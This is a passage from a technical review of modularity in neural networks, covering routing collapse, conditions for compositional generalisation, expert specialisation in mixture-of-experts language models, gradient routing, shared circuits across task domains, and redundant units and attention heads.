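*R* is the number of rules. The collapse score is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module is never active. The networks with learned routing collapsed significantly, and more so as the number of rules grew. Scores for how closely the modules matched the rules also worsened with more rules. Random routing showed almost no collapse but poor specialisation, so a balancing term that only evened out module use would not have fixed the poor specialisation.

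The results for Modular-op are the most informative. Its router received only the rule label, so the two numbers could not affect its routing, yet it still fell well short of the correct division of rules among modules. One reason may be that every module also received the label. This lets a single module learn several rules, and nothing in the loss penalises that. Mittal and colleagues trained without a balancing term and suggest adding one as a possible remedy.

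Each rule in these tasks had its own randomly chosen weights, so there was little for the modules to share. The tasks test whether training separates different operations, but not whether it would merge two copies of the same operation.

### How the modules connect

Even when a designer decides what each module should do, the connections between the modules can determine whether the network generalises. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures of five scattered letters and digits and questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 objects and four relations make 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, training paired each first object with only one second object. The networks saw 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896.

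Their modular network had three modules of the same type, one for each word of the question. The word determined some or all of the module's weights, so "A" selected the same weights whether it came first or second. In that sense, the designers had built in reuse. They compared two layouts:

- In the tree layout, the first module receives the image and the first object, and the second receives the image and the second object. The third combines their outputs using the relation.
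- In the chain layout, the first module passes its output to the second, which passes its output to the third. Only the first module receives the image.

The tree answered almost all the new questions correctly, while the chain did barely better than guessing. Both can represent the right answers, and the chain did well when training included every question. But its second module takes the first one's output as input, so the two can learn particular pairs of objects instead of learning to find each object separately. Among the undivided networks, MAC got 14% of the new questions wrong on average, and FiLM got 35% wrong.

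The module network had help that the others lacked. As *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out, a direct comparison is not possible when one kind of network receives the best layout in advance. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore also made the network learn its layout. It started with some probability of using the tree rather than the chain, and gradient descent adjusted that probability. The table gives averages for the hardest version, with two types of module:

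| Initial probability of the tree | Residual modules: final probability | Residual modules: errors | Find modules: final probability | Find modules: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 32% | 0.00 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Training mostly kept a layout that was already likely. A starting probability of 0.1 is higher than we would expect in a realistic problem, which would have far more than two layouts to choose from.

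In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use. When training paired each object with one partner, the average error was 27%. With two partners, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect. A little more variety in the data thus replaced much of what the designers had otherwise specified by hand.

### When a network can recover the true components

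Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, worked out which combinations a network has to see. In their theory, a "teacher" network generates the data and a "student" network learns from it. The teacher has *M* modules, each of which is a full set of weights Θ for the first layer of a small network. Each task mixes a few of the modules:

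W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Most of the numbers *z* are zero. A network that produces another network's weights in this way is called a hypernetwork. The student has the same design but is given only inputs and outputs, so it has to learn the modules and infer the mixture for each task.

Schug and colleagues prove that a student with no error on the training tasks will also solve every other mixture, including ones it has never seen, under three main conditions:

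- *Compositional support*: every module appears in at least one training task.
- *Connected support*: the training tasks link all the modules together. No group of modules appears only in tasks of its own.
- *No overparameterisation*: the student has the same number of modules and hidden units as the teacher.

The student's modules can be mixtures of the teacher's rather than copies, as long as the student can recover every original module by mixing them again. The number of training tasks needed grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

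The second condition is the least obvious. If there are six modules and the training tasks combine 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, the student uses every module during training but may still fail on a task that combines 1 and 6.

The reason is that hidden units have no fixed order. Suppose the network has two hidden ReLU units and adds up their activities. For a certain input, module 1 gives the two units totals of 1 and 0, while module 6 gives them −1 and 0. Combining the modules adds these totals unit by unit, so both units receive 0 and the correct output is 0. Now suppose the student learned modules 4, 5 and 6 with the two units swapped. It still gets every training task right, because all the modules within a task use the same order. But when it combines modules 1 and 6, its units receive 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 − 1 = −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is 1 instead of 0.

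Adding a fifth set of tasks that combines modules 3 and 4 solves the problem, because the student then has to use one order throughout. The double-addition task of Csordás and colleagues lacks this kind of link, as does the routing task of Saxe and colleagues when each input domain is paired with only one output domain during training.

The third condition fails if, for example, the student has more modules than there are training tasks. It can then use a separate module for each task without learning what the tasks have in common.

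In experiments that supported the theory, Schug and colleagues found that students recovered the teacher's modules much better when the tasks were connected. In a harder version with several layers and limited data, hypernetworks solved tasks that combined modules in new ways, but two designs not divided into modules did not. When every training task used a single module, the hypernetworks failed to combine the modules, even though training had covered each one.

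A few spare units and modules helped training succeed. When tasks switched modules on or off, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or more than twice its modules, but spare capacity did no apparent harm when tasks used continuously varying mixtures of modules. The students also did worse on tasks that combined more modules than any training task had.

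The proof covers networks that have already reached zero error, and Schug and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that gradient descent will reach it. Other experiments suggest that it sometimes does not. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), an undivided network beat an ordinary modular one on a task built from sine waves. The modular network did better only after a special learning rule had set the input directions each module uses. By contrast, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that four supplied modules learned the four functions in their task, up to scaling, once the modules were large enough.

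### From a few networks to hundreds of experts

Language models are far from meeting these conditions. They have no known set of true components, and their developers add experts mainly to gain capacity with little extra computation. Salatiello writes that Jacobs and colleagues used the basic formula, a weighted sum of expert outputs, in 1991, and that Shazeer and colleagues used it in 2017. Shazeer and colleagues made the sum sparse, so that only a few experts run for each input.

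More recent designs also include shared experts, which are always active. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind them in the DeepSeek models. Almost all text requires certain common knowledge. If every expert is routed, each has to learn this knowledge for its own tokens, which creates many copies. A shared expert processes every token, so it can hold one copy and the routed experts can specialise.

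Wang and colleagues tested whether language models route questions from different domains to the same experts. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, grouped into nine broad domains such as physics, law and business, and the humanities. For each domain and layer, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight. They compared the lists by intersection over union, as Csordás and colleagues did with masks. This is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has eight experts and seven are on both, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would score about 0.07.

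The average score was about 0.87 in all three models, so almost the same experts ranked highest in every domain. Wang and colleagues call these experts a standing committee. One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, already has two shared experts, yet its routed experts overlapped just as much. Wang and colleagues conclude from examples that the committee handles sentence structure and reasoning while other experts supply specialised knowledge.

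The figure of 0.87 may overstate the overlap, because by default Wang and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice test, that token may well be the same whatever the subject, and it comes just before the model answers. The experts that lead at that token could be specialists in answering multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues also suggest that balancing terms hold models back by working against the committee, but they examined only finished models. Testing this suggestion would require training models with and without a balancing term.

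### Topic, token or neither

An expert might handle one topic, one type of token (such as punctuation or verbs), or an assortment of unrelated things. Lasy and colleagues argue that experts handle assortments. Text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to take many. They asked whether the categories that go to one expert are related.

To find out, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something a person can describe. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have all 20 features in one group. If features were assigned to experts at random,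 each expert's 20 would fall into about 16.6 groups on average. The measured average was 11.3 groups for a layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 for a layer of OLMoE.

These experts did not have one topic each, though their features were more closely related than expected by chance. Lasy and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated categories is useful because categories that rarely occur together can share units within an expert without interfering with each other.

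Such an expert has many functions, so it is not a module in the usual sense. It also complicates the idea of a standing committee, because an expert that is active for both mathematics and law may perform an operation the two domains share, or it may use different units for each.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at those units. For each domain, they scored every unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output:

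importance = √(sum over tokens of (p × a)²) × ‖w‖

Here *p* is the routing weight of the unit's expert (zero if the router did not select it), *a* is the unit's activity, and ‖w‖ is the length of its list of outgoing weights. They took the top 6.25% of units in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and repeated this with a second sample from each domain. Across six models:

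| Sets of top units compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| two samples from the same domain | 58–74% |
| samples from different domains | 15–24% |
| random sets | about 6% |

Because *p* is part of the score, routing alone could produce some of this difference. But the top units inside each expert were also similar across the two samples from a domain. The overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would have been if the samples had matched only in the number of top units from each expert. Removing the top units harmed the model's performance, so the model did rely on them.

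Zhou and colleagues identified the units that were important in exactly one domain and found them unevenly distributed across experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts held more than their share of a domain's exclusive units, and together these experts held 66–83% of them. The router favoured such experts for their own domain, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3 but by less than 4 in an older Qwen model. Most experts still served several domains, so a researcher who looks only at routing might see weak specialisation or none, which helps to reconcile the conflicting accounts of experts.

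Zhou and colleagues also attribute part of the overlap between domains to words that occur in every domain. Most of the difference between domains remained when they compared them on those shared words alone, so vocabulary does not explain all of it. Task format also mattered. Within the same subject, multiple-choice text and free text shared only 35% of their top units, averaged over several cut-offs, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format. This adds to the doubt about measurements taken at the end of multiple-choice questions.

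Two other papers propose stricter definitions of a specialist. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) calls an expert a domain expert only if the text that the router sends to it and the words that its output makes more likely both concentrate on the same topic. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) takes the experts used most for each language and counts one as exclusive only if a single language dominates its use. A test of reuse would also have to show that an expert performs the same operation in each language it is used for.

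### Removing experts or using them alone

Ordinary training gives little reason to expect that one could delete a mathematics expert or run it on its own, as one could with a true module. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the layer adds up the outputs of eight experts for each token, so no expert ever has to produce a full answer by itself. The same was true of the groups of units in the photograph experiment from *Sparse Competition during Training* when they all stayed active during training.

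Zhou and colleagues pruned models without regard to the boundaries between experts, keeping the units that mattered most across domains. With 75% of the experts' units, six models retained 91–98% of their original performance on average. In one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, this method outperformed removing whole experts by about three percentage points over eleven tests. Removing half of the units reduced memory use by 36–43%.

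Dividing a network at the boundaries of its experts therefore seems to be a poor way to delete or reuse a single behaviour. Better boundaries may also be hard to choose early in training. Zhou and colleagues compared successive snapshots of three families of models and found that the ranking of experts was comparatively stable during pretraining, while the ranking of the units kept changing. The units' ranking hardly changed during later fine-tuning.

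Zhou and colleagues pruned models after ordinary training, so their results don't show whether a different kind of training could make experts separable. The photograph experiment suggests that such training would have to make each expert, or each small set of experts, work without the rest. One option would be to restrict every document to a few experts, so that the model could not spread a topic over the whole layer.

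### Choosing which weights learn from which data

A more direct approach is to decide in advance where the network will learn a behaviour. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the researcher labels some of the training data and assigns each label to a region of the network. When the network makes an error on a labelled example, only the weights in that label's region change.

The method works by masking the gradient. Let *h* be the activity of a unit and *m* its mask for the current example. In the calculation, *h* is replaced by

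m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

The function stop leaves the value of *h* unchanged but lets no gradient through. The result always equals *h*, so the network's output stays the same, but the gradient is multiplied by *m*. With *m* = 1, the weights before this unit learn from the example as usual, and with *m* = 0, they receive no gradient through the unit. Most applications in *Gradient Routing* use only these two values. The masks can cover just part of the data or part of the network.

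Gradient routing blocks only the gradient, whereas a closed gate or an unselected expert also blocks the activations. Under gradient routing, every region can still contribute to every answer, which limits what the method can guarantee.

One example is a network that adds the outputs of two linear regions, each of which receives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It must return *a*+*b* when *c* and *d* are zero, and *c*+*d* when *a* and *b* are zero. All the weights start at zero. If training uses the first kind of example to update only region 1 and the second kind to update only region 2, each region learns one sum. Region 1's weights from *c* and *d* stay at zero, because only the second kind of example could change them, and those updates are blocked. If region 1 is then removed, the network can still compute *c*+*d* but not *a*+*b*.

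If both kinds of example use the same two numbers, the network must return *a*+*b* for each. The researcher routes half of the examples to region 1 and half to region 2. Both regions are active on every example, so when one improves, it reduces the error left for the other to correct. Each ends up contributing half the sum, and removing one region halves every answer, regardless of the example's label.

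Real data fall somewhere between these cases. If a developer routes medical documents to one region of the network, that region receives corrections for the network's mistakes in grammar and punctuation as well as in medicine. The network may come to rely on what the region learns when processing other text, and deleting the region would then harm performance on that text too. A medical document without a label can also teach the same medical facts to the rest of the network, where they would survive the deletion.

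Separation also reduces reuse, as it did for groups that compete for inputs. In the first case, the masks produced two adders where one might have been enough. Each region has to learn its own copy of any operation that other regions also need, unless the researcher leaves that operation in a part of the network that learns from all the data.

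## Shared and separate circuits in trained language models

Developers train most language models without gradient routing or any other pressure to keep behaviours in separate places. To find out which parts such a model uses for a task, researchers look for the task's circuit, the set of components that account for the model's behaviour on it. These components may be attention heads, connections, or neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward networks. If the circuits for two tasks share many components, the model may be reusing a part.

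### Attribution patching

Take the problem 86 + 15, whose answer is 101. To test one neuron directly, a researcher can replace its activity with the activity it has on 86 + 16, and see how far the model's output shifts from 101 towards 102. That takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large model has millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on both problems and record every neuron's activity.
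2. Take the model's score for 101 minus its score for 102.
3. Use the gradient to find how much this difference would change for a small increase in each neuron's activity.
4. Multiply that rate by the gap between the neuron's two activities.

Three invented neurons show what the result measures:

| Neuron | Activity on 86 + 15 | Activity on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
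| responds to the 86 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| responds to the second number, but nothing later uses it | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| responds to the second number and affects the answer | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The zero in the top row reflects a limitation of the method. The addition depends on the 86, but a neuron that handles it has the same activity on both problems, as does a neuron that recognises the plus sign. The method finds the neurons whose activity differs between the two problems, which may be only some of those that do the addition.

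The estimate also assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the neuron's activity. This can fail if, for example, a later unit outputs only the amount by which that activity exceeds 2. When the activity falls from 3 to 1, the unit's output falls by 1, but the slope at 3 predicts a fall of 2 and the slope at 1 predicts no change. Averaging the slope over several points in between gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

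### Four domains in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A physical task might ask whether an object floats or sinks, and a social task might ask how somebody feels after losing a competition. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested in brain scans.

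The study used six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none with built-in modules. For each task, it listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). It then compared the lists by intersection over union.

The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference appeared in all six models. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups roughly matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The neurons for each domain were mostly in the same middle and late layers, but they were different neurons. Only language also had many neurons in the early layers.

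Two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. The domains are separable, but an overlap of 12.9% between two lists of equal length means that only about 23% of the top neurons for one task are also on the list for a typical related task.

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by replacing the activity of one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task. The replacement values came from the alternative version of that other task, as if the neurons were processing 86 + 16 while the rest of the model processed 86 + 15. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

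| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because its 20 tasks form 190 pairs, about two thirds of all within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the within-domain loss would be 19 points instead of 26. For social reasoning, the difference between the losses within and outside the domain was not statistically significant.

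The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. The replacement values remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with these values, but only 8.0 when Han and colleagues used each neuron's average activity and 6.2 when they used zero. The loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 points to 1.8 with average activity and 3.7 with zero. The losses within each domain were still larger than those outside it, so the separation does not depend on the method. However, the main figure of 25.9 points mostly measures how far changing these neurons can mislead the model, rather than how much the model relies on them. Other parts of the model may also compensate when the neurons are silenced.

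One example from the model's generated text comes closer to a double dissociation. Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the language neurons left the physics right but made the grammar faulty, while zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons left the grammar sound but made the physics wrong. To get this result, they had to zero the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, and they show it for only a single question.

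### How much depends on the list and the prompts

The contrast between domains weakens as the lists get longer:

| Neurons listed for each task | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Expected for random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With the top 5% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlap only 1.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. Han and colleagues suggest that the most important neurons are specialised, while neurons with weaker effects serve many tasks. Longer lists of neurons also overlap more just because they cover more of the model. Either way, whether two domains appear to share neurons depends on how small a contribution counts.

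The lists also leave out attention heads and cover neurons only at the last token before the answer. A part that works on earlier tokens, such as one that parses the question, could be used in every domain without appearing on any list.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which might explain some of the overlap. Han and colleagues tried to recover the domains from the prompts alone, using four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. The best measure reached an agreement of 0.39, half the figure for neurons. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure, but the effect was much smaller with the whole-sentence measure than with the three word-based ones. Similar prompts probably account for some of the overlap, but not all of it.

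Task format is harder to rule out, and it might be one reason why physical reasoning overlaps more with other domains than language does. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and three of the social tasks also start with two.

As another control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, and its neurons showed only a split between language and everything else. GPT-2 also represents the meanings of physical and social words, so they conclude that the finer divisions depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

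That conclusion may be right, but the comparison supports it less than it appears to. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make a model's answers to two versions of a problem differ, and GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little difference to explain. GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training, as well as in ability.

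### Grammar and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, divided domains differently, into formal and functional tasks. Formal tasks concern the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", while functional tasks use language to work something out, such as which object is in which box. They compared five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

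Their circuits consist of connections between components, where a component is an attention head or a whole feed-forward layer. They ranked the connections by attribution, averaging the gradient over intermediate points, and kept the smallest number that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured this by the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's performance, m_∅ is its performance when all activity comes from an altered prompt ("the key on the cabinet"), and m_C is its performance when only the connections outside the circuit carry that altered activity. Suppose performance is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. If m = 0.8, m_∅ = −0.8 and m_C = 0.56, then F = (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85.

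The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11. It was only slightly higher between circuits for two formal tasks (0.15) than between circuits for a formal and a functional task (0.11), so there was no common grammar circuit. However, differences in circuit size also kept the overlaps low. The circuit for verb agreement had 0.71% of the model's connections on average and the circuit for naming an object's colour had 3.00%, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.24.

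Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it recovered. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 from one functional task to another, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the two kinds. By this measure, the formal tasks formed a group of their own. Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts all connections equally, while faithfulness depends mostly on the ones with large effects. Still, a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another task is a poor substitute for that task's own circuit.

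Han and colleagues found a much clearer separation between language and reasoning. This may be partly because their language tasks are more alike than Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks, since five of the eight test grammatical agreement. Circuit size may also explain some of the difference. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with neurons, the circuits covered roughly a quarter of the model, and in Han and colleagues' results the contrast fades well before circuits get that large.

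Hanna and colleagues also found that every circuit included every feed-forward layer. This does not by itself show heavy reuse, because two tasks can use different neurons in the same layer, as Han and colleagues found for their four domains. Shared neurons can also serve different functions. Saha and colleagues found that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces that share units.

### One circuit for two tasks

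Testing for reuse also means checking what the shared components do. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced what each attention head in GPT-2 Medium does in two tasks. In one, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model must supply "Matthew". In the other, the text lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

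Both circuits have three steps:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repeated word | "Robert" occurs twice | "pencil" occurs twice |
| Direct the later heads | inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | content-gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy a word to the output | mover heads copy "Matthew" | mover heads copy "blue" |

The heads for the first and last steps were largely the same. Altogether, 25 of the 32 heads in at least one circuit were in both, an overlap of 78%. But a circuit for choosing a plausible end year for a war shared only 17% of its components with the name circuit and 22% with the colour circuit.

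GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7%.

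The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers in effect marked the wrong colours for the model. Better evidence is that the mover heads attended less to those colours, just as they do to the repeated name in the other task. A connection that training had developed for one task therefore worked in another, where the model had not been using it properly.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model could not do this by itself because information about which object the question concerns arrives too late. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13, and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. If so, the same obstacle prevents a transformer from using a fact stored in too early a layer.

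In larger versions of GPT-2, the two tasks shared fewer of the most important heads, with five of the top ten shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the important heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, and five of the top ten from the name task had the same role in the colour task. The larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and rely on different ones for each task, in which case it would be reusing a method but not the same heads.

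The two tasks most clearly share the copying of an answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that the components shared by its own two yes-or-no tasks might weigh evidence in both, or might only prepare the answer. Merullo and colleagues' results for capital cities fit the second possibility. Four of the seven heads that supplied the capital's name were mover heads from the other two tasks, but the earlier steps were mostly different.

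### Addition in numerals, words and code

Arithmetic offers a cleaner test of reuse, since the same operation can appear in many forms. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared problems in numerals with problems in three written languages across 13 models. For each format, it took the top 1% of units and measured their overlap with the units for numerals:

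| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is higher than the 0.005 or so expected from random lists, so the models use some of the same units across notations and languages. Models with more overlap were also more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend for Italian was not significant. This is consistent with shared units helping a model apply what it learned from numerals. But low accuracy could also cause low overlap, because a model that cannot solve a problem in Italian may have no proper circuit for it to share.

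A model can have shared units without having a general procedure for addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each favour certain answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 of a model most strongly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

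Rules like this can combine to give exact answers. Suppose one neuron makes every answer from 95 to 104 more likely when the two numbers are near 86 and 15, and another makes every answer ending in 1 more likely when the last digits are 6 and 5. Only 101 fits both rules. Neither neuron can add in general, and neither would help with 340 + 212. But both could also respond to "eighty-six plus fifteen", and the model would then be reusing them across formats.

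*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports evidence that a model can lack a single circuit for addition and still reuse the same neurons across problem formats. It ranked the neurons that matter for symbolic arithmetic, code and word problems, then compared the rankings. As the comparison included more neurons from each ranking, the overlap among all three formats rose to a peak and then fell, for each of the four basic operations. The top-ranked neurons form a small core of heuristic neurons shared by all three formats, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format.

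Unlike a true adder, a set of narrow rules extends to a new format only for the numbers those rules already cover.

Heuristics also make the results of attribution patching sensitive to the choice of problem pairs. Changing 86 + 15 to 86 + 16 barely changes the size of the answer, so the neuron for answers from 95 to 104 would get a score near zero and the neuron for last digits would get a high one. Changing 86 + 15 to 186 + 15 keeps the last digit the same, so the scores would be reversed. One of Han and colleagues' example pairs in numerals changes an operand by 2, while one in words changes one by 100. Such differences could make the two formats look more separate than they are.

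Prompts can also make circuits look more alike. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes a control for this, a task that shows the model the same equations but requires no calculation. If the circuit for that task resembled the one for solving the equations, the overlap would come from reading numbers and symbols rather than from arithmetic.

### Why the domains separate

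Han and colleagues argue that energy costs cannot explain the separation, because nothing in a language model's loss penalises active neurons. In Dorrell and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, units separated only when activity was penalised and could not be negative. The two results don't conflict, because Han and colleagues found a much looser kind of separation than one variable per unit. Their domains had different top neurons but shared many lower-ranked ones.

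The study's proposed explanation is interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time. If the same neurons handled all of these, the signals could get mixed up, and learning about one could damage what the model had learned about another. This is plausible, but the study examined only finished models, not the training process. Learning speed is another possible explanation, as it was for the context-specific units in Johnston and Fusi's small networks.

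Telling these explanations apart would require training models that differ in only one respect. One could train the same architecture on two collections of documents with equal amounts of physical and social reasoning, mixed within documents in one collection and kept in separate documents in the other. If interference within a text matters, the circuits for the two kinds of reasoning should overlap less in the model trained on the mixed documents.

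## Redundant copies and self-repair

Comparing the circuits for two tasks works best when each circuit includes every part that can do the job. A network may have several such parts, because training improves all of them at once and removing the extras would do little to reduce the loss.

When several parallel parts feed the same output, each receives corrections for the same error, so they can all improve together even though they start from different random weights. Once their combined output is correct, the error is zero and the corrections stop, so no correction shrinks a surplus part.

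How evenly the parts contribute depends on how many weights each contains in series. Suppose two linear paths start with strengths of 0.001 and 0.002, with equal weights within each path, and are trained until their strengths add up to 1. If each path is a single weight, both receive the same correction and end almost equal. If each has two weights, it grows in proportion to its current strength, so the second path stays twice as strong as the first. With three weights, the stronger path grows faster even relative to its current strength, and it ends up providing almost all of the total.

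Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, can change this outcome. If *k* equal paths share a total strength of 1 and each contains *L* weights, every weight is (1/k)^(1/L). The sum of the squared weights is then

k × L × (1/k)^(2/L) = L × k^(1 − 2/L)

| Weights in each path | Final strengths without weight decay | Penalty for one path | Two equal paths | Eight equal paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
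| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.03 and 0.97 | 3 | 3.78 | 6 |

With k copies, the weight-decay penalty is 1/k for single weights, 2 for paths of two weights regardless of k, and 3k^(1/3) for paths of three. Weight decay therefore encourages duplicates in the first case, has no effect on them in the second and discourages them in the third. Only the weights inside the duplicated part count towards *L*, since copies can share whatever comes before and after them.

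Dropout favours duplicates more directly. Suppose training switches off each copy half the time and doubles the output of those that remain. A single copy then gives 0 or 2 instead of 1, so its squared error is always 1. With *k* copies sharing the output equally, the average squared error is 1/*k*, or 0.25 for four copies.

### Copies that all work at once

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found duplication in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the layer's units and silenced the rest, without retraining. In a network with 512 units in that layer, trained on small colour photographs, about 100 random units were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map from such a subset could also reproduce the whole layer's activity, with only small errors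 that looked like independent noise.

Doimo and colleagues call a subset of this size a clone. The network in effect averages over its clones, which reduces the noise in its answers. Although the layer contains several copies of the same information, no unit needs an exact duplicate. Almost any 100 units can serve as a clone, so there are no boundaries between clones that would divide the layer into modules.

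Clones appeared only when the network trained with weight decay and reached zero error on its training images. A network trained on ImageNet had no clones, even with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, but it misclassified about 8% of its training images. The calculation above doesn't explain why weight decay was necessary, because splitting a path with two or more weights doesn't reduce the weight decay penalty, and every path through a hidden unit has at least two. Weight decay may instead have removed traces of the random starting weights, which made the units differ in ways unrelated to the task.

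Attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence, can also duplicate each other. An *induction head* looks for an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers to perform induction. The network saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then saw one of the characters again and had to give its label. All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour, although training did not use dropout.

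Removing any one head lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The strongest head alone reached about 98%, as did the other seven together. All eight heads were active in the intact network, so the remaining heads did not have to change their behaviour to compensate.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together, so the extra heads helped during training even though the finished network hardly needed them. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network, which fits the race argument. For the other heads, the order of learning speed did not match the order of strength, perhaps because some heads learn faster once another has formed.

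### Parts that respond to damage

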